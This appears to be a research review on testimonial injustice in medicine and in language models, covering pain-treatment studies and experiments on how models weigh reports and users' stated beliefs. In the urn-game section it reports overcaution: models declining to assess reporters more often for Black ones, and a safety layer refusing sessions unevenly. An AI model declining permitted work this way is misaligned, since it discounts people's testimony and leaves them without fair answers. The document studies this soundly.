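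Because the notes were assigned to readers at random, the wording must have caused the difference. But the notes differed in about 20 places, including the mention of a trip to McDonald's, which has nothing to do with whether the man was in pain. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the doubt markers. Real notes seldom contain so much loaded language at once, and real doctors can also look at the patient.

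It does show how one doctor's doubt can spread to colleagues who have never met the patient. If the first doctor was wrong, the patient then has to convince people who have already read that he exaggerates.

### Women's pain

Studies of pain relief come closer to what matters to patients because they record treatment as well as words. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits et al., 2024) analysed 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in two countries. Women were less likely than men to be prescribed pain relief, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' reported pain scores. Nurses were also 10% less likely to record women's pain scores than men's. King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men* reports that the prescribing gap appeared at every pain score, in every age group, and with both male and female physicians.

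A gap in prescriptions doesn't prove disbelief, because doctors might believe a woman's pain score and still hold back for fear of side effects. Guzikevits and colleagues therefore also gave 109 nurses written descriptions of patients, and the nurses judged the women's pain to be less intense than the men's. This is better evidence about belief, but it comes from nurses reading about invented patients, not from the physicians who wrote the prescriptions.

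*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,888 cases from a helicopter rescue service in Germany. Men and women reported the same average pain, 4.94 out of 10, but 57.1% of the men received opioids, compared with 50.0% of the women.

Much of that gap arose because the men's conditions were more severe on average and more of the men had been injured. After adjustment for severity, injury, age and the physician's sex, a woman's odds of receiving an opioid were about 0.9 times a man's. If 57% of men received one, about 55% of comparable women would. The adjustment did not include the pain score, but women received less pain relief than men whether their pain was mild, moderate or severe.

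The women's pain had also fallen about as much as the men's by the time they reached hospital. Schmidt and colleagues can't say whether this is because women respond better to the drugs, because crews used other methods, or because of how they recorded the scores. The similar drop in pain makes it harder to be sure that the women were undertreated.

*Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* shows how much such adjustments can change a finding. On the general medicine service of a large American hospital, women at first appeared to receive more opioids than men, but they also reported more pain and were more likely to have cancer. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, women were less likely than men to receive opioids on the ward, though not at discharge.

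Research on what clinicians think has mostly reached similar conclusions. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, a review, found that clinicians were more likely to see women's pain as exaggerated or psychosomatic, especially when there was no visible sign of disease. However, one study it covers found the opposite, that clinicians considered women credible when they reported more pain. Another review, *"Brave Men" and "Emotional Women"*, found that some women with chronic pain were mistrusted because they looked too well to be ill, and others because they did not look good enough.

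### What patients describe

Medical records contain only what staff chose to write, so researchers have to ask people what disbelief does to them. García-Rodríguez, Biedma-Velázquez and Serrano-del-Rosal (2023) did this in 19 long interviews in Spain, reported in *Undermine Sufferers' Testimonies to Avoid Social Impacts of Pain*. One woman cried when a physiotherapist touched her, and he told her to see a psychiatrist. Another worked in healthcare, and her physician colleagues dismissed her migraines as headaches. She sometimes kept seeing patients between intravenous doses of painkiller, with the catheter wrapped to look like a splint for a sprained wrist.

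By hiding her pain, she kept her reputation as a reliable worker, but she also hid the evidence that might have convinced her colleagues. People who expect disbelief may make it more likely by hiding their pain. Such details would be hard to find in any record. However, the 19 interviews can't show how common disbelief is, because García-Rodríguez and colleagues recruited people through patient associations and a fieldwork company and chose them to represent as many kinds of pain as possible. The researchers also did not hear the physiotherapist's side.

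Not being believed can also make people doubt themselves. In *Whose Body is it Anyway?*, Gunn recalls falling ill at 16. As test after test came back more or less normal, some doctors decided she was exaggerating or mentally ill, and even those who wanted to believe her began to think she must be mistaken. Eventually she wondered whether she was in pain at all. In the debate over testimonial injustice, Perrine considered this kind of self-doubt the clearest case of harm to someone as a knower.

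Normal test results are a particular problem for people with myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). No test can confirm the illness, which causes disabling fatigue that rest does not relieve, often with pain and poor concentration. Carel and Kidd draw on a documentary in which families say professionals stopped believing them once tests came back normal. In extreme cases, authorities took children away because they suspected the parents of harming them.

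Byrne (2020), in *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, accepts that patients with ME/CFS face prejudice but warns against seeing it everywhere. In one set of interviews, family doctors explained why they hesitated to diagnose the condition, and one worried that the label could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Blease and colleagues, who study how doctors treat these patients, had taken that remark as a sign of disbelief. Byrne points out that doctors can diagnose ME/CFS only by ruling out everything else, which takes time, and that they may reasonably wonder whether a diagnosis will help when there is no effective treatment.

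The family doctors' doubts were mostly about a diagnosis. A patient who says "I can't get out of bed after a short walk" is describing what happens to her. When she says "I have ME", she is also explaining it, and a doctor can question the explanation without doubting her exhaustion. Byrne's reading is convincing for doctors who keep to that distinction. It would not excuse another family doctor, quoted by Byrne, who described a personality type that is "chronic fatigue waiting to happen".

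### Objections and replies

Doctors must sometimes doubt their patients. Carel and Kidd give the example of people with Munchausen syndrome, who fake illness or make themselves ill for complex psychological reasons. Doctors normally believe them at first, assuming that nobody seeks treatment without being ill, and may waste a lot of time before finding out that the story is false. Kidd and Carel add that dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries make people less reliable.

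Beach and colleagues reply that they are concerned with the difference between groups and aren't accusing any individual doctor. They also suggest that doctors record doubt by writing "patient is uncertain of some details", so that the next doctor knows where the gaps are, instead of "poor historian", which casts doubt on everything the patient says.

Sometimes it is reasonable to doubt a patient at first but a mistake to continue after the evidence changes. Crichton and colleagues describe a former nun whose house had smoke damage. She said that she had burned incense for years to drive away evil spirits, and she was detained on a psychiatric ward. Someone had to find out whether she was likely to start a fire. During a week on the ward, she showed no psychotic symptoms and did not try to light anything, but her psychiatrist still maintained that she was psychotic. A tribunal found that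 her beliefs were compatible with her faith and ended the detention.

Patients can also feel unheard by a doctor who believes them. Cardiff University's *Testimonial injustice in healthcare* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a patient with a cut wrist who asks for painkillers while a doctor is stitching it. The doctor says there is no need because he is almost done. He may believe that the patient is in pain but know that the pills would not work in time. In that case, his only failure is not acknowledging the pain, and the remedy would be better communication rather than training against bias.

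Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) make much the same point about the woman in the delivery room in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*. If the doctor had only one stitch left, numbing her would have meant at least two more needle pricks, and so more pain. Nobody reports asking the doctor for his reasons or asking the woman whether she felt disbelieved.

Kidd and Carel had already doubted the value of communication training, which they say tends to teach superficial habits such as eye contact and leaves the patient just as powerless. They have a point, but one sentence of explanation would still have helped the woman, because she could then have said whether she wanted the injection anyway.

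Nielsen and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody has shown that the injustice framework fits ordinary care. Its supporters argue from individual cases, have no agreed way to measure the injustice, and cite one another's early claims as if someone had tested them. In most of the cases, nothing shows that the doctor was prejudiced rather than mistaken. Doctors also ignore some remarks because they are medically irrelevant, which doesn't mean they think the patient is lying. One physician told Carel and Kidd of patients who say things like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts".

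Nielsen and colleagues say they found no study that measured how much epistemic injustice there is in medicine. The studies of medical notes partly fill that gap, and Beach's team presented its 2021 results as evidence of testimonial injustice. But a count of doubt markers can't show a doctor's motives, so the critics are right that the case is unproven on Fricker's strict definition. The case is stronger on Perrine's broader definition, which does not require prejudice.

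### From the clinic to the chatbot

A doctor can press on a sore abdomen or order a scan. A chatbot usually has only the user's words, so it has less evidence to contradict them and fewer ways to catch a mistake. Unless the user supplies test results, it normally has none to rank above the user's account. It could still make a similar error by ranking general knowledge above that account, for instance by telling users that their symptoms are too unusual to be real.

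Medical notes pass one doctor's doubts about a patient on to the next. A chatbot often has no such history when someone starts a new conversation, so it assesses their account without those earlier doubts. That advantage disappears when a model reads a patient's notes or helps to write them.

Doctors also control things that people need, including strong painkillers, sick notes and discharge from a ward. A chatbot can't withhold any of these, and a user who gets a dismissive answer can ask elsewhere, but it can still do harm by persuading someone that a serious symptom is nothing to worry about. People have less reason to deceive a chatbot because it has no drugs to give them, so it lacks one of a doctor's better grounds for suspicion. The exceptions are mostly requests for dangerous information.

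A chatbot can misjudge what is relevant or fail to acknowledge what a user has said. Hurry can't be the explanation, because a chatbot does not interrupt users after 18 seconds.

Of these three methods, experiments are the best suited to studying AI systems. Nurses who read the same case twice, once about a man and once about a woman, would probably guess the purpose of the study. But researchers can give a model the same message in thousands of separate conversations, changing only one detail, and compare the replies.

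## Experiments in which the correct weight of a report is known

Comparing two versions of a message can show that a model treats them differently, but not which of them it treats correctly. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a conclusion was, then added a sentence that made it more or less likely. In 13 of 15 configurations, the sentence moved the estimate 2 to 9 percentage points less when it began "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something the model had learned. Some discount for hearsay seems reasonable, but nobody knows how far each sentence should have moved the estimate, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the estimates moved too much or too little.

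To know the right answer, experimenters have to fix the probabilities in advance. Psychologists have done this since the 1960s with bags of coloured chips, to study how people revise their beliefs. Arnold and colleagues adapted the method into a trust game for language models.

### The two-urn game

One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The program that runs the game secretly picks an urn and shows the model a chip from it. A simulated second participant draws another chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The model must estimate the probability that the urn is the mostly red one. The report is true 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't include this figure, so the model must state its own estimate of the participant's reliability, from 0 to 1, before using the report.

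Suppose that 80% of the chips in the red urn are red, 80% of those in the blue urn are blue, and the two urns are equally likely. A reporter who tells the truth 80% of the time draws a chip and says "red". If the urn is the red one, the reporter either drew a red chip and told the truth (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or drew a blue chip and misreported it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the probability of a "red" report is 0.68. If the urn is the blue one, the probability is 0.32 (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). The model should therefore raise its probability for the red urn from 50% to 68%. If it had seen a red chip drawn itself, it should have raised it to 80%.

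In general, let p be the share of red chips in the red urn (and of blue chips in the blue urn), and q the probability that the reporter tells the truth. A red report is then worth

ℓ(q) = log [ (1 − p + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1)) ]

The fraction is how many times more likely the report is under the red urn than under the blue one, about 2.1 in the example. Taking the logarithm lets the model add the value of the report to the value of the chip it saw. A report from someone who is always right (q = 1) counts as much as a chip the model sees itself. At q = 0.5 the report carries no information. Because a reporter who always lies is as informative as one who is always truthful, a report with q below 0.5 should count as evidence for the other urn.

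A model that distrusts the reporter and puts their reliability at 0.6 would move from 50% to 56%, while a model that declines to assess them uses 0.5 and stays at 50%. Declining can also make a model ignore a correction. If the model has seen a red chip and is at 80%, a report of "blue" from an 80% reliable speaker should lower it to 65%, but a model that declines to assess the speaker stays at 80%.

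Arnold and colleagues found that the models' answers spiked at exactly 0.5, while no more than 1.4% in any configuration fell between 0.5 and 0.6. This suggests that declining is not just extreme distrust, which would make the answers thin out gradually towards 0.5. The researchers had explained 0.5 as "no information" in the prompt, which might have encouraged that answer, so they reran the game without the explanation. Declining became less common, but 11.7% of answers were still exactly 0.5 and none fell just above it.

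The models' usual justification was that they had no track record for the reporter, and several concluded that the report was therefore as likely to be false as true. That follows only if habitual liars are as common as honest people. This conclusion treats someone who has just looked at a chip as no more reliable about its colour than a coin toss.

The experimenters know that the reporter is right 80% of the time, but the model doesn't have this figure, so an answer of 0.7 or 0.9 is not necessarily the result of bad reasoning. Different answers about the same chip and the same words are much harder to defend when only the reporter's race has changed.

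### Which reporters the models ignored

The prompt introduced the reporter with one of 22 descriptions. One was "another participant". Four included an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, and nine used a single word for a race, ethnicity or nationality. The other eight combined race (Black or white), gender (male or female) and role (professor or elementary-school pupil).

Arnold and colleagues ran the game on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran four of the models at both low and high reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, which made ten configurations in all. Each configuration played 30 sessions with each description, for a total of 6,600 sessions in English. The urns, chips and reports were the same for all ten.

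The gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller OpenAI model, at high effort. It declined to assess 46% of the reporters the prompt described as Black and 9% of those it described as white. When it did assess them, it trusted the Black reporters slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. Gaps between single descriptions were sometimes larger. In one configuration, the model declined to assess a Black schoolboy in 77% of sessions and a white schoolboy in 17%, though there were only 30 sessions for each.

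Other models behaved very differently, as these figures from Arnold and colleagues show:

| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black reporters | Declined, white reporters | Trust when assessed, Black | Trust when assessed, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
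| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Terra either ignored reporters or trusted them completely, and at low effort it ignored white reporters more often. Haiku ignored about three quarters of all reporters. Opus assessed every reporter in 1,320 sessions. In the tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, a safety layer refused 54% of sessions before the model wrote anything. It refused 66% of sessions with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one. Because results varied so much between models, the 46% and 9%, which come from one model at one setting, don't show what language models do in general.

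Descriptions unrelated to race, such as being tall or arriving late, also made models decline more often than the phrase "another participant" did. Some of the effect seems to come from describing the reporter at all, and race words add to it in some models.

Arnold and colleagues expected more reasoning to widen the racial gap, and in their regression Luna's gap did grow, from 21 to 39 points. With more reasoning, Luna declined more Black reporters and fewer white ones, so its overall rate of declining hardly changed (31% at low effort, 30% at high). Sonnet's overall rate rose from 8% to 23%, while Terra's fell from 39% to 33%, so more reasoning did not consistently make models decline more.

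Another 2,760 sessions, all on the OpenAI models, were in Spanish. In English, 65% of the justifications for declining a "Black" reporter cited that identity. In Spanish, none did when the reporter was described as *negro*, the ordinary translation, but 70% did when the word was *afrodescendiente*. The English word "Indigenous" came up in 3% of justifications and the Spanish *indígena* in 37%. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to treat particular words as sensitive, regardless of which group the words refer to.

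This is evidence about the reasons models wrote down, which poorly predict the numbers they gave. Luna wrote that it had no independent information about a Black professor's honesty and gave him 0.5. Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant and no reason to doubt their word, and gave them 0.9.

### What average trust conceals

Each time a model declines, the reporter's reliability drops to 0.5 from the value the model would have given. The average loss is the size of that drop multiplied by how often the model declines. For Luna at high effort, the average loss was 0.46 × (0.85 − 0.5), or about 0.16, for Black reporters and 0.09 × (0.81 − 0.5), or about 0.03, for White reporters.

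After subtracting those losses from the trust each group received when assessed, Black reporters were treated as 0.69 reliable overall and white reporters as 0.78, although both told the truth 80% of the time. With the urns in the worked example, a red report would on average have moved the model from 50% to 61% if the reporter was Black and to 67% if the reporter was white, compared with the correct 68%.

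Arnold and colleagues call this loss the invisibilization deficit, after a Latin American term for leaving Afro-descendant and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its people. They liken it to testimonial injustice, except that it appears to come from an attempt to correct for prejudice.

Auditors often drop refusals and non-answers before comparing groups. An auditor who did that here would find that Luna trusted Black reporters more than white reporters, by 0.04. An auditor who kept every session would find average trust 0.09 lower for Black reporters, which is the right direction but too small. Refusals and non-answers lowered trust in Black reporters by 0.135 more than in white reporters, but the extra trust in the remaining sessions offset part of that difference.

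For male professors, the average reliability rating hid the entire difference in treatment. Luna declined to assess the Black professor in 27% of sessions and the white professor in 10%, yet both had an average reliability of 0.77. For the averages to match, Luna must have rated the Black professor at about 0.87 when it did assess him, against 0.80 for the white professor. If these were real people, the Black professors whom Luna declined to assess would gain nothing from the higher ratings it gave to other Black professors.

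The extra weight Luna gave to Black reporters may partly reflect which sessions it declined. Under the least favourable assumption about those sessions, the difference shrinks to 0.01 but does not disappear. Opus, which declined no sessions, also gave more weight to Black reporters.

### Instructions that backfired

Arnold and colleagues tested a fix that a developer might try first, telling the model to take more care. They warned Luna, at low effort, that the participant's reports "are not always accurate". The warning is true, since one report in five is false, and slightly lower trust would have been a sensible response. Luna's trust fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77, when it still assessed the reporter. But it declined to assess 72% of Black reporters, up from 34%, and 37% of white reporters, up from 13%, so the gap between the groups grew from 21 to 35 points.

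The researchers also told the model that the description was irrelevant and that it should assess this participant like any other. It then declined between 63% and 93% of each group, including reporters with no description.

Arnold and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can follow a rule against judging people by their race in two ways. It can ignore the person's race and still use their report, but then it has to work out how much it would have trusted them if it hadn't known their race. Or it can decline to judge the person, which is simpler. On this account, reminding a model to be fair makes it decline more often.

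The account fits the results, though the experiment doesn't test it directly. The high rates for undescribed reporters also suggest a more mundane explanation. Both instructions draw attention to the reporter's reliability, but the prompt contains no information about it, and Luna usually declined after remarking that this information was missing.

### Scoring against the truth

Arnold and colleagues then kept the wording and changed the rules. Each session now lasted up to twelve rounds with the same reporter. The program treated the reliability figure the model gave as a forecast that the report was true, and scored it as 1 minus the square of the error. A figure of 0.8 scored 0.96 if the report was true and 0.36 if it was false.

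Scoring alone made most models worse. When Luna at low effort never found out whether the reports were true, it declined 97% to 100% of reporters in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Without scoring, it gave them 0.81 on average. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters, while Haiku declined fewer than before and Opus did not change.

The scoring rule helps explain Luna's retreat to 0.5. That forecast scores 0.75 whether or not the report is true. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.84 on average if the reporter is right 80% of the time, but the model will never see evidence of the reporter's accuracy, and the score falls to 0.36 whenever a report is false. Answering 0.5 is therefore the cautious choice.

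In the third version, the program showed the model the reporter's chip after each round. Luna's trust still began near 0.5, but rose to 0.76 by the end. Arnold and colleagues found that Luna's trust followed Laplace's rule of succession, which divides one more than the number of true reports so far by two more than the total number of reports so far. The rule gives 0.5 before any reports and about 0.75 after eleven reports from someone who is right 80% of the time.

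Luna learned equally fast about Black and white reporters with identical records. In four of the five configurations tested this way, the gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. Opus reached a gap that small after initially trusting the Black reporter at 0.90 and the white one at 0.82, then lowering both as false reports came in.

This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it would be hard to reproduce in a conversation. Both OpenAI models and Sonnet reached equal treatment by first declining 80% to 100% of all reporters. The school librarian who tells a chatbot that the lift is broken makes only one report, so she is always in the first round, and the chatbot will probably never be told whether she was right.

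### When models give a report too much weight

The reporter in the game also differs from her in other ways. They are a third party, not the user. The prompt gives their race, they talk about a chip rather than themselves, and the answer has no consequences. They also hedge their report with "for what it's worth" and say they aren't sure how much it shows, which may encourage a model to ignore it.

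*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines a case where the report does come from the person receiving the advice. Models recommended what share of a client's investments to put in stocks, based on facts about the client and the client's answer to a question about their attitude to risk. People answer such questions differently from one occasion to the next, so researchers can calculate how much an answer should count. The less consistent people's answers are, and the better the other facts already predict them, the less a single answer should affect the advice. For example, if answers on two occasions had a correlation of 0.6 and the facts predicted 40% of the variation in answers, the correct weight would be (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or one third.

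According to the study's calculation, an adviser should give the answer 0.33 of the influence it would have if it were exact. Five of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave it 0.96 or more. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave it 0.89 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave it 0.77. All seven therefore trusted the user's word too much, whereas Luna trusted reporters too little in the urn game.

It is less clear that they were wrong to do so. An adviser who follows the benchmark replaces part of what clients say about their feelings with a prediction based on their other details. This may estimate their attitude to risk more accurately, but a client who says she couldn't bear to lose money is also saying what she wants. Asking her a second question about risk would improve the estimate without overriding what she said.

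Small models can also give too much weight to third parties. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor, a friend or a dog "thinks" the answer is C. In one experiment, the prompt stated how often the source was right. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance and should have no influence, and a source that does worse should push the model away from its suggestion. Versions of Qwen and Gemma with about 2 billion parameters moved towards the suggestion even when the stated accuracy was zero.

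Raising the source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% increased its influence, but by only a quarter of the correct amount in Qwen and less than a tenth in Gemma. Explicit warnings not to trust the source reduced its influence but did not remove it. Guo and colleagues chose small models because they needed hundreds of answers to each question, and the leading models may do better. Still, neither these models nor Luna responded proportionately to a warning. Luna mostly stopped assessing reporters, while Qwen and Gemma kept following a source they had been given good reason to ignore.

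### Judging a speaker and using the judgement

To weigh a report properly, a model has to estimate how reliable the speaker is and then apply that estimate. In the urn game, nine of the ten configurations applied their stated estimates with almost perfect arithmetic, so their errors came from the estimates. But the game explicitly asks for an estimate. In ordinary use a model has to think of making one unprompted, and other experiments suggest that models often fail to do this.

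In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. The models changed their answers by almost the same amount whether the site was reliable or not. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was about 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match.

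The researchers then had the models rate each site before answering again. These ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the sites' real reliability, but the models used them only partly: the correlation between a model's rating and how far it changed its answer was 0.46. Asking for a rating first raised the correlation between how far the models changed their answers and the sites' real reliability to 0.09. That is still very low, but the instruction helped, unlike those in the urn game, possibly because the models had some information about news sites to draw on and none about the reporter with the chip. The newest model in this study was GPT-5, from 2025.

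Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, looked for the same problem in conversations where evidence arrives gradually. Their simplest task is to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, and the correct estimate follows Laplace's rule. The seven open models they tested, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, usually adjusted their estimates in the right direction. But the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

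Their medical triage task is much closer to self-report. The researchers took 100 descriptions of symptoms, each labeled from "emergency" to "routine", and split each one into five to eight facts. Another model played the patient and revealed one fact per message in one of four styles: accurate, exaggerated, understated, or interpreted through a diagnosis found online.

In one case, the patient has had a dull ache in the chest for two days that spread briefly to the left shoulder and gets worse on the stairs. The exaggerating patient is "really freaking out". The one who plays it down says it's probably nothing and his wife insisted he ask. A third has been reading about angina and is sure he has it. The urgency is the same for all of them, so a model has to allow for how each patient talks while still taking into account the shoulder pain and the worsening on the stairs.

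By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the correct style a probability of about 80%, where guessing would give 25%. Yet their errors about urgency stayed roughly constant as the symptoms accumulated. Samanta and colleagues then told each model which style it had inferred and asked it to focus on the symptoms rather than the patient's framing. Several of the medium-sized and large models improved, though not reliably.

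The patient's style can't explain all the errors, because the models also made errors when the patient reported accurately. They misjudged between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases, often by calling them emergencies. Five of the seven models were also less likely to choose the right level of urgency after talking to an accurate patient than after receiving the same facts one by one without a conversation.

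These are Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, well behind the current ones. The triage task, unlike the urn task, has no exact answer, so the dataset's labels serve as the correct answers. The patients are simulated, and each keeps to one style throughout. The design also makes style and urgency independent, so a frightened patient is no more likely to be seriously ill than a calm one. Outside the simulation, people are often frightened because their symptoms are severe. A model that learned from the simulated patients to lower its estimate of urgency whenever a person sounds afraid could repeat the mistake of doctors who presume that ill people are over-emotional.

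## Tests of whether models accept users' stated beliefs and identities

Unlike the reports in the urn game, some self-reports can be given the right weight without arithmetic. If a user writes "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains", the claim about brains is a myth, but a model has almost no reason to doubt that the user believes it, because users have first-person authority about their own beliefs. A model that answers as if the user did not hold the belief has discounted the report, even if what it says about the brain is correct.

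### Beliefs that happen to be false

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a test of 13,000 questions. It puts each of 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 kinds of question. One kind is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable.

The right answer is always yes, because the question is about the user's belief and the user has just stated it. One of the false statements is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. A user who says they believe this has the pope and the religion wrong, but they still believe it.

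OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of the true statements but only 64.4% of the false ones. A larger version of the study, covering 24 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. There, DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, fell from over 90% on true statements to 14.4% on false ones. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. Older models were 38.6% less likely, so the newer models were only slightly better.

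The newer models got 91.5% right when the researchers asked them to check the false statements, so ignorance doesn't explain this result. They could also attribute false beliefs to other people. When the believer was "Mary" instead of "I", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. Among the 15 models in the 2024 version, average accuracy was 80.7% on third-person questions and 54.4% on first-person ones. The models readily accepted that Mary held a false belief but often did not accept that the user did, even though only the user could report the belief directly.

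Some coverage got the finding backwards. The summary in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* states that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", but the press release reproduced below it describes models that corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (Dolan, 2025) reported the finding accurately. A developer who relied on the Scimex summary would train models to correct people more, which would probably make them do worse on this test.

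A model can acknowledge a belief and correct it in the same reply. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), KaBLE co-author James Zou uses the myth that people use only 10% of their brains as an example. He says that if he tells ChatGPT he believes this and then asks what fraction of the brain he believes people use, the model asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth. The reply "You said 10%, but that's a myth" would have answered his question and corrected the belief. Zou cares about this because it is hard to tailor advice to someone without knowing what they believe.

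### Does the odd question cause the result?

People almost never state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. A listener who hears "I believe the Crusade was against Buddhists. Do I believe that?" will likely take the question to mean "Am I right?". The same question about Mary is less strange, because the speaker might be checking whether the listener was paying attention. Part of the gap between "I" and "Mary" may therefore come from models answering "Am I right?" instead of the literal question.

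Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, offer good evidence for this reading. They ran the first-person question on ten models with downloadable weights, replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower, and with "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher. A model that had no concept of a user's false belief should not be so sensitive to the verb.

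In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or above when users said they were 0% to 80% confident in a belief, but at 100% confidence, accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model. The models were most likely to deny a false belief when users said they were certain of it, perhaps because total confidence prompted them to check the claim.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Another AI model classified a sample of 9,000 of these explanations and found that 43% included a check of whether the statement was true. On false statements, explanations with such a check led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for those without one. Nguyen and Salim then added one sentence telling the models that their job was "not fact checking" but answering the question about the user's stated belief. Accuracy on false statements,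 averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. When they instead told the models to check facts first, it fell to 37.2%.

The models they tested include some from 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. Nguyen and Salim's results for "I believe" show how little the release date predicts:

| Model | True statements | False statements | False statements, told not to check facts |
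|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Google's Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, had almost no gap, while a newer and nominally larger Qwen model denied two thirds of users' false beliefs. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

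Tests of related skills in newer closed models concern other people's beliefs rather than the user's. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), frontier models made no errors when asked what one character thinks another wrongly believes. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5 on a stricter test of tracking who believes and knows what. Given KaBLE's results for "Mary", such scores may not carry over to users' own beliefs.

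Models can evidently get better at both respecting users' beliefs and resisting their errors. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 16 models adopted a user's belief when answering a question about the world, and found that bigger models were generally less swayed. Nguyen and Salim found that within the Llama and Gemma families, bigger models were also better at acknowledging users' false beliefs.

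KaBLE therefore suggests that models tend to answer questions about the user as if they were questions about the world, but it is only weak evidence that they disbelieve people. Answering this way can do harm outside the test. Nguyen and Salim mention note-taking and emotional support, where users may want a model to record or respond to what they think without judging whether it is true. Encouragingly, an instruction easily fixes the problem, but users would have to know to give it.

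### Reading a model's picture of the user

Each belief in KaBLE applies to only one sentence, whereas a user's stated age or gender should apply throughout a conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models treat it that way. In their experiment, a probe sometimes detected a different gender from the one a simulated user had stated. The value of that finding depends on what a probe can measure.

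As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe for gender holds one list of weights for each possible answer: female, male, non-binary or "no information". For each answer g it computes

score(g) = w_g · h + b_g

which means multiplying every number in h by its weight, adding up the products and then adding a constant. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading.

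Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions in which the user either gave a personal detail, such as being 16, or gave none. After each introduction, they inserted the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the model's internal activations at that point. They later inserted the same sentence at several stages of longer conversations, without leaving it in the dialogue.

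When users talked about neutral things such as bread and watching movies, the models mostly retained what the users had said about themselves. After six rounds, the probe for Llama still matched the stated group more than 90% of the time, though for OLMo it fell to 67% on age. The probes matched less often when users' interests were stereotypical of a different group from the one they had stated. Gemma 2 9B was the most affected of the three models. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe indicated the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%. For example, if a white user kept mentioning things like miso soup, the probe was more likely to indicate Asian than white.

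However, accurate probes can be misleading. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a study by Chen and colleagues, whose probes read users' age, gender, education and social status from a Llama 2 model with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the conversations, without a language model, did about as well. The probes might only have been detecting vocabulary, so their accuracy could not establish that the model represented these traits.

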